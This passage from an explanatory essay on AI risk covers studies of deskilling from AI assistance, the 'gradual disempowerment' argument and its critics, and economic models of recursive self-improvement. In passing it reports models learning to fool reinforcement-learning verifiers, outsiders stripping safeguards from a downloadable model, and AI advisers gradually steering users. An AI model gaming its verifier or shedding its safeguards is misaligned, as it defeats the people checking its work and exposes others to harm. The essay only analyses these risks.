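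The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. For Pedersen's experienced doctors, the figure was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss of skill among experienced doctors would fit both results, and nobody has shown a large one. Many of the Norwegian doctors also used AI for only about a hundred procedures each, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 30 after it was removed. In one of the trials Sánchez reviews, much of the benefit from AI came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, most of which the Norwegian measure would miss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, called that study "a reassuring signal".

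### What happened to people who were still learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils. According to PsyPost, it covered four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed to protect learning, or no AI. Those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI while practising, but 17 percent lower on a later test taken without AI. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so the chatbot very likely caused the difference, but they studied only one school and one subject, with a model that is now old.

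*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in adults after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and on the last three problems the AI group solved 57 percent and the others 74 percent. The researchers realised that they had exaggerated the gap by excluding people who did badly early on, because AI had helped weak participants avoid exclusion. When they repeated the experiment with 667 people and a test beforehand, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent and the others 77 percent.

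People are very unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so this result probably has more to do with effort and warming up than with lost skill. Participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up. The harm was greatest among those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and more motivated people may have preferred hints.

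*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions from ordinary classes over ten years on ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. In placement tests on a related platform, the same shift appeared only when students were unsupervised.

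The researchers then looked at supervised test questions that the software had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. Students who would otherwise have got 70 percent right would get about 64 percent. The estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and the plausible range for the drop is 2 to 44 percent. The data on study time and test answers also came from separate datasets, so the study can't show that the students who rushed their homework were the ones who did worse on the test. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, as FutureEd notes, and most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, whose platform they studied. Still, cheating explains the pattern better than a general decline in maths, because the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 percent in unsupervised tests.

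*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the closest experiment for work rather than school. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used, and let half ask an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group was not clearly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

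Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. The four who let the AI write everything finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took about 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are too small to prove much, and the quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. The assistant was also a chatbot from 2024, and Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents to harm learning more, because users don't have to think about how to phrase a question.

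Of these studies, Kosmyna and colleagues' 2025 study of essay writing attracted the most attention and is the weakest. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting what they had just written, and some effects lingered when they later wrote without it. The researchers called this "cognitive debt", as *PAUSE* (2026) recounts.

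Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a reliable version of the study would have needed about 159 people. Only 18 took part in the final session, in which people switched tools, and the preprint gives contradictory accounts of which switched group quoted more accurately. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who wrote unaided, which doesn't fit the theory that each extra bit of help adds to the debt. People may also struggle to quote an essay because they didn't write much of it, which would be weak evidence about their ability to write another.

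### Whether the loop closes

These experiments support the claim that delegation reduces practice and that beginners then learn less. There is less evidence for the rest of the loop. Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors suggests that people who learned with AI would also be worse at checking it. In the studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and bad advice misled even doctors who had training in AI. Those doctors trusted the AI too much, but no one has shown that a loss of skill was the reason.

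Whether people then delegate more is the least certain step, and in the model it matters most in the long run. Some findings suggest that they do. Four of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study began by asking the AI a question or two and ended by handing it all the coding. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people preferred the most automated help even though it did less to support their thinking.

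People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The pupils in Turkey who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. People who don't notice that they are losing a skill have no reason to practise it more. But an embarrassing mistake can make them check AI's work more carefully for a while, and employers can limit what staff delegate to it. A study that regularly tested the same workers without AI over several years could show whether they lose skills despite such safeguards.

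### Help that teaches and skills nobody misses

The design of the tool makes a large difference. In the Turkish experiment, the version built to protect learning gave hints and held back the answer. Pupils who used it did 127 percent better in practice than those without AI, and it removed most of the harm in the later test. But KQED points out that its users did no better in that test than pupils who had practised without AI.

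Other results are more hopeful. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on maths problems. Those who got hints from ChatGPT learned clearly more than those with no help, and about as much as those who got hints from human tutors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which call-centre workers who had used AI suggestions stayed faster during outages of the AI, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. But learners have to choose a hint-giving tutor over an ordinary chatbot, which is faster and which they can usually open too.

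Some skills are not worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which took over calculation and let accountants spend more time on tax strategy. Accountants could safely lose practice at adding by hand because the software adds correctly every time, and spotting a wrong entry takes knowledge of the business, not speed at sums. Remembering the exact syntax of a programming language may also become unnecessary. A skill is risky to lose if the machine still makes mistakes and people need that same skill to catch them.

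New skills may replace the old ones. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing AI and correcting its output, may be a new kind of work with its own skills. Narayanan told his audience in *What will be left for us to work on?* that now is the best time to build skills that complement AI, along with taste and judgement. He is probably right about experienced engineers, who have spent years writing and repairing programs. It is less clear whether beginners can acquire the same judgement by supervising from the first day. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), which draws on the experience of practising developers, predicts that expertise will shift towards overall design and knowing when to step in, and raises the question of how junior developers would learn these skills.

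### Where future experts come from

Most professions train people by giving them the easier work. Junior programmers fix small bugs and junior doctors read routine scans. Over several years, they gain the experience to handle difficult cases. AI tends to take over the easier work first. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, argues that beginners can gain the most from AI while they have it but also run the greatest risk of never developing expertise.

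If employers also hire fewer beginners, as payroll data suggest they may have begun to do in some occupations, the shortage of experts will come much later. Suppose the same number of people join a profession each year and stay for 40 years, and the profession then halves its intake for ten years. At the end of that decade it has an eighth fewer people, but all of the missing people are junior, and employers may not notice the loss. Twenty years after that, the profession has only half as many people with 20 to 30 years' experience as it would have had, and employers can't train more quickly.

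Each firm has a reason to let this happen, because training is expensive and a firm that skips it can hope to hire experts trained elsewhere. That stops working once most firms skip training. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* also cites evidence that AI adds disproportionately to the reviewing and maintenance that experts do, which presumably leaves them less time to teach.

The loss of skills would matter little if AI became good enough to do the experts' work too. Society would then depend on systems that few people understood, but the systems would work. The danger is greatest if, for decades, AI handles routine cases well but experts are still needed for the rest.

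### When lost skill would be a catastrophe

For now, deskilling looks like a drawback that is often worth accepting. If the Polish result is right, deskilling means that doctors find adenomas in 6 fewer patients per hundred when they work without AI. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, or about 14 more patients per hundred. If both figures held in the same clinic, the AI would have to be switched off about 70 percent of the time before patients lost out overall. The real balance is probably less favourable, since the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI.

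A profession can rebuild a lost skill while some people still have it. In the model, an expert whose skill has fallen to 0.3 and who goes back to doing everything by hand reaches 0.59 after five years and needs more than 18 years to get back to 0.9. This is probably too pessimistic, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But the estimate also assumes that the old way of working still exists. Once the last people who practised a skill have retired, their successors have to work it out again from records, and by Bainbridge's argument, records don't teach much without practice. AI tutors could help, unless the AI is wrong about what people need to relearn.

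Lost skill would become a catastrophe only if several conditions held at once. The skill would have to be essential to keeping people alive or society running, and nearly every country would have to have lost it. The AI doing the work would have to fail in a way that its developers couldn't repair or that no one could detect. The damage would also have to happen faster than people could relearn the skill. The experiments found nothing close to this, and differences between countries and firms make it unlikely that a skill would disappear everywhere at once.

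The most worrying exception is the skill of judging AI systems themselves. Because a few companies develop the most advanced systems, this skill would have to be lost in far fewer places than medical skill would before it disappeared entirely. Nobody could then tell whether the other systems were working properly.

Professions can find out early whether they are losing a skill by regularly testing people without AI. The transplant specialists recommend periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors, much like Bainbridge's spells of manual control. Hospitals have licensing bodies that could require this, but most software companies have no such body, and they are handing work to AI fastest.

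## How human influence could shrink without a takeover

Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it. This gives ordinary people some influence even where nobody asks their opinion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this influence by doing the same work better and more cheaply. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone, and even if people kept all their skills.

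### The argument in six claims

1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems useful to them partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI does more of the labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
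4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can turn money into political influence, for example, and use that influence to make more money.
6. If several systems stop serving people at once, people may lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually perhaps the ability to feed themselves.

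Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much depends on the need for human labour and thought, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without that need. For the same reason, nobody has been able to test their claim directly. They call the final outcome an existential catastrophe. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

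The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought machine learning could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by making people much better at getting what they can measure, and he doubted that an AI catastrophe would start with a malicious system surprising its makers. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, whose writer has doubts about the story, explains that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than other goals, and that this gap is much wider for machine learning than for people and institutions. For example, a hospital that told an AI system to shorten waiting times might see its figures improve greatly without its patients becoming any healthier.

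The slow decline Christiano describes comes from pursuing poor measures of what people want. The one Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue even if every AI system did what its operator asked, because competing operators may all ask for things that reduce most people's influence.

### A richer economy with lower wages

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. People earn money mainly by working, and firms make what people want because people have that money to spend.

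Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays out 60 of it in wages. AI then triples output to 300, but the share paid in wages falls to 10 percent. Wages fall from 60 to 30, while the income of those who own the machines, land and companies rises from 40 to 270. People who used to live on wages now depend on owning something or on transfers such as pensions or a basic income. Giving workers back what they lost would take 30 of the owners' 270, only about 11 percent, but workers can no longer get it by threatening to stop work.

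Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people stay well off but control a shrinking proportion of the economy. In the example, people might receive 120 of the 300 from wages, shares and benefits, while AI systems decided how to spend the other 180. People would have 20 percent more than before, but would direct 40 percent of the economy instead of all of it.

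In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose they had only their 30 in wages, and AI companies' demand for land and energy had doubled the price of necessities. Their wages would then buy a quarter of the necessities they used to. Other things, such as entertainment, might still be cheap and plentiful.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario, imagined by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which an economy could grow while people became poorer. Automated companies would form a "production web", trading mostly with each other instead of relying on human customers. For example, a mine could supply a chip factory, which could supply a data centre, which could run the mine, without anyone producing food.

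Several pressures push firms to hand work and decisions to AI. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to a faster competitor that relies on AI. Copying an AI system is much cheaper than training another expert. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to software. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it, which adds to the loss of skills.

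Labour's share of GDP stayed stable through electrification and computers, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will cut it to 10 percent. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI could take over nearly all thinking, though they assume this rather than show it. Employers have hired fewer young workers in some occupations exposed to AI, but by mid-2026 there was no widespread loss of jobs. Rising wages would not refute the argument either, because in the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

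### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Until now these could spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems came to write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading however badly it harmed people.

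Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading.

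*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a reader who found much of the argument unconvincing, argues that people would still choose what to watch and read. It predicts that those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy people who were thriving. Kulveit replied in a comment that culture shapes what people want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States but are run by people in India and Pakistan with little money.

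Another commenter doubted that the side with more money would automatically win. If groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 percent of AI-made content, their content might still be about as engaging as the other 99 percent, because there is a limit to how engaged people can be. The cultural argument is therefore fairly weak by itself, but it would be much stronger if people had already lost their money and legal protection.

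### Governments that need fewer citizens

States have relied on people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make governments more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. AI could weaken all these checks. Taxes on AI companies could replace income tax, software could replace officials who use their own judgement, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

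The closest existing cases are oil states and other rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the rulers of these states can use this income to keep elites and the army loyal. Citizens may be comfortable and still have little say, which is relative disempowerment.

Resource wealth doesn't always have this effect, though. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay much of its tax. Such institutions would be harder to preserve in a state that needed almost nobody's labour.

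*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should pass a tax on AI use early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would make governments rely more on AI and less on workers for revenue.

### Why fixing one system can weaken another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can do harm, although people often assume that the systems will correct each other because governments regulate markets and voters choose governments. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both public policy and public attitudes.

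If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. Officials they could once vote out may control their access to food. Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that people count on each system to be fixed by another. They expect the state to fix the economy, culture and democracy to fix the state, and economic policy or regulation to fix culture. Each answer is reasonable, but it assumes that at least one system still needs people.

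In the LessWrong comments on Kulveit's post, a reader asked why modern economies support so many people who don't work. Others replied that working people care about relatives who can't work, and that societies have sometimes treated people appallingly when they considered them useless. Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that a state looks after only those it needs, but they can vote, they worked for decades under a promise of support, and their children pay taxes. Nobody knows how well such promises would hold if hardly anyone worked.

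### Whether owners would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI does all the work, all the income goes to the AI's owners, who are people. Competition doesn't force them to give up ownership, because an owner can let AI systems run a business without supervision and still keep the profit. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. On this view, power would become highly concentrated, but some people would still have it.

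Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, but the King has little say in how the money is spent. The writer of the notes answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, while people who live entirely on investments have no other income.

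David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads.

A commenter on the notes pointed out that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, his son James II lost the throne, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to others. This looks more like a series of takeovers than a slow drift. Aristocrats are a better example of slow drift, since many stayed rich while their influence shrank. But their power went to other people, which supports the prediction that power will become concentrated better than the prediction that everyone will lose it.

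The notes include a guess that if researchers solved alignment, everyone losing power would be a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Influence lost to a few owners would be easier to recover than influence lost to machines, because human rulers die, quarrel and sometimes change their minds, though the difference might seem small to most people.

### Whether aligned AI would help

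People with capable and honest AI advisers could learn what was happening and defend their interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI system to represent them politically. It adds that handing decisions to an aligned system might be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

Kulveit responds by asking whom the system is aligned with. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case ministers could end up merely approving the AI's decisions. Or it might serve one leader personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Either could happen even if the system worked exactly as its developers intended.

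Ministers would probably notice a sudden, obvious loss of influence and change the system's goals. But if each decision seemed better than the one they would have made themselves, they would have little reason to object. Aligned AI would therefore protect ordinary people only if they had access to it and it served them when their interests conflicted with those of its supplier. Both conditions depend on law and competition as well as technical research.

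### Strikes, revolts and political backlash

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, leave out the people who would fight back. He argues that real societies also have feedback that slows a trend down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

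He also expects people to act before the technology arrives. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widely believed warning about powerful AI could lead people to stop or redirect its development. He calls this a "social singularity", and it could make predictions of disempowerment self-defeating.

Politics could also have the opposite effect. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and income depend on the industry and who defend its growth. Others may grow attached to AI companions and resent attempts to restrict them. Countries will probably differ too, since the European Union has stricter laws than the United States and China's government keeps tighter control of its companies. Human influence is therefore less likely to decline uniformly worldwide, although Kulveit and colleagues worry that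 countries that hold back on AI will lose economic power to those that don't.

Jedlička is right that an account without resistance is incomplete, but his examples also show the limits of resistance. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as he acknowledges. The writers had leverage because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. They also expect automated policing to make revolts easier to predict and suppress. Backlash is therefore a strong check on disempowerment while employers and armies still need people, but probably a weak one afterwards. Jedlička concedes that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in charge.

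### What people could measure

People are more likely to resist in time if they can see their influence shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, how many major company decisions AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. These are all indirect measures of human influence. For example, a law can be complicated and still do what voters want.

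*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, gives a reason to distrust the labour share in particular. It argues that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, culture and the economy could drift away from those values while people still had jobs, and labour's share could look healthy for years.

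*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how an AI system that can only give advice could still come to control what one user does. Its influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it. A test before release might correctly show that no single answer could do much harm, yet miss this growth. To detect it, companies would need to keep measuring after release and follow the same users over time. Neither paper shows that a whole society is losing influence, because a person who trusts a chatbot too much can still vote against the interests of the company that made it.

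### Whether people could coordinate in time

The argument depends most on the claim that people could not coordinate before losing the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Limits on AI would cost money, so firms would have a reason to evade them, and a country that held back alone could fall behind.

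Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year if both limit AI's role, and 2 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gains 4 until the other finds out, after which both abandon the limits for good. Suppose too that each country values next year's gains at 80 percent of this year's. Cheating then pays only if it stays hidden for *k* years, where

0.8ᵏ < ½

The limits hold if each country can detect cheating within three years, because 0.8³ is 0.512, but not if it takes four, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the limits depend on inspection. The limits would also fail if a few years of cheating gave one country a permanent lead, because the other could no longer punish it.

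*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about such agreements because only a few governments and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. It also gives reasons coordination might fail. There could be around twenty leading companies and several rival blocs. The people in charge might stay rich and safe, so they would have little selfish reason to stop. One country's AI might be unable to check another's without access to secret code and training data, which neither side would want to share.

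A slow change can also leave little time to react at the end. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Automated high-speed trading had taken years to spread, but share prices collapsed, erasing almost $1 trillion, and rebounded in less than half an hour. Because prices recovered, the comparison supports the warning about speed but not the claim that the loss of control would be permanent.

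AI companies paused some training after security incidents in 2026, but a slow loss of influence might never produce an alarming incident. The best time to act is while workers and voters still have leverage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests taxing AI to give everyone money to invest, and letting them spend only the returns. In the example economy, assets that paid workers 30 a year would restore their old income without a yearly vote on benefits. Governments could create such a fund most easily before wages fell, but wages might still be rising then, and few voters would see a need for it.

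## Whether AI progress will level off, continue or accelerate itself

Gradual disempowerment and the loss of a profession's skills both take years, so people would have some time to notice and respond. An abrupt takeover is more plausible if AI improves so quickly that each new system is too capable for the tests and safeguards built for the last one. Recursive self-improvement could make progress that fast. If progress levels off, the slow scenarios and attacks by people using existing systems matter more.

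The change could be hard to notice. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, reports how a panel at an AI conference in Berkeley imagined it. In early 2027, AI agents write most of the code and humans design the experiments. By mid-year the agents run most experiments while humans read summaries, and by the end of the year the agents set the research agenda. No one ever decides to hand over control, so a regulator would struggle to say where the limit should be. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timeline, but the conference attracts people who already take it seriously.

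### The levelling-off scenario

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five possible futures. In one, "The Plateau", companies run short of high-quality training text. They rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program called a verifier marks the results. This works well for maths and code, but each field needs its own verifier, and models often learn to fool it instead of mastering the task. A trade war and an economic downturn then dry up funding, and by late 2026 progress has mostly stalled.

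In one scenario, the leading company takes a risk in early 2027 on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending, the result is disappointing and AI shares crash. Useful tools remain, many of them able to run on a phone, and by 2029 people see AI as just another tool. In the other ending, the training run succeeds and rivals copy the method. One of them publishes its model for anyone to download, and outsiders strip out the safeguards, which leads to a wave of automated hacking. This second ending is not really a plateau, since it starts with a breakthrough. Even the first involves a lot of change, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that existing systems are enough to change work and culture.

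The scenario's dates have not held up. Funding was still plentiful in late 2026, when Anthropic launched very successfully on the stock market. AI abilities also kept growing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the length of tasks that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers' median forecast had been that such models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably managed 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, but because it passed almost the whole test, the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

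The reasons behind the scenario have held up better. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), three researchers discuss what technical obstacle could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggests that models might master everything people can turn into a test and still do poorly at other things, though he thinks this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. A model's weakest skills hold the work back, so one that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

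### A model of self-improvement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of research. In it, *A* is the level of software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. If a new method halves the computing power needed, *A* doubles. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Writing *R* for research effort and *k* for a constant, software improves at the rate

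dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and at 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 52 percent faster. β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes 41 percent longer than the one before. Progress never stops in this model, but it keeps slowing down. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by adding staff and chips every year.

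Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives a percentage growth rate of

(dA/dt) / A = k × A^(λ−β)

so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
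|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | About 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | About 11% longer | 16.7 years |

A fairly small change in β therefore determines whether full automation leads to acceleration, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not include β. Even when progress accelerates, it can do so slowly at first. In the first row, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient before the pace of improvement has doubled. The formula then gives infinite progress after about 15 years, which means that some limit outside the model would stop the acceleration before then.

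Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that research effort rises in step with software. They estimate the loop from three numbers, whose product has to exceed 1:

(λ/β) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of software on AI ability)

They estimate the first at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

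The middle number is the hardest to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point, so the loop has about three fifths of the strength it needs. People tend to exaggerate such gains, which suggests that the true figure is lower. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so the current figure may be higher.

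*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that fast progress does not show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose new tools gave researchers a one-time boost that made them 3.2 times as productive. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the pace of progress would double immediately. If research effort then stayed the same, the pace would return to its original level once software had improved fourfold. A loop can also start to sustain itself before anyone sees an acceleration. If companies learn from each other, the whole field can speed itself up even when no single company could.

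### Chips, experiments and data

The simple model overstates how much AI would speed up research, because research takes experiments as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed set of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. If research effort therefore rises only as *A* to the power *a*, progress accelerates only if *a* × λ is larger than β. With the values in the first row of the table, *a* would have to be above 0.83, so a moderate shortage of experiments would be enough to prevent acceleration.

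It is a fair reply that better software also lets researchers run more experiments with the same computing power, but this helps less if they can learn what they need only from very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 for small ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that software might improve half as fast if the computing power for training stayed constant. That would halve the ratio of λ to β, from 1.2 to 0.6 in the first row, and Forethought accepts that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion. The concession is more credible because the rest of the essay argues that an explosion is likely.

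Companies can buy more chips with the money that more capable AI brings in. This second loop is slower because data centres have to be built, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Money is also limited. A company that spent $10 billion a year on computing and tripled it every year would be spending over $7 trillion after six years, close to a quarter of American GDP. Falling chip prices would delay that limit but not remove it.

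AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two stages of training each use half the computing power and AI cuts one stage's use to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is best at improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a program run faster.

Forethought describes two ways a shortage of data could slow self-improvement. First, today's models can use current methods because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, but nobody will have written about a method that AI has just invented. Second, companies have improved their data mostly by collecting the work of human experts, and AI that is better than those experts would have to produce better data from scratch.

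Forethought thinks each step might take 50 percent longer as a result, but that later steps would still be shorter than earlier ones. In the growth model, this slowdown lowers *k* without changing λ or β. That holds only if the slowdown is the same at every step. If good data became harder to make with each step, β would rise, and the acceleration could stop.

Forethought also expects AI researchers to find a method that learns new jobs from as few examples as a person needs. It points out that AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either Go or chess, although a network trained on one game is bad at the other. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists think AI could transform the world within a year of automating its own improvement. That timeline depends on finding such a method quickly, and nobody has yet demonstrated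 one.

### Why the usual measurements have become unreliable

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR times people doing a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model can work unsupervised, and a 50 percent success rate would be too low for most jobs.

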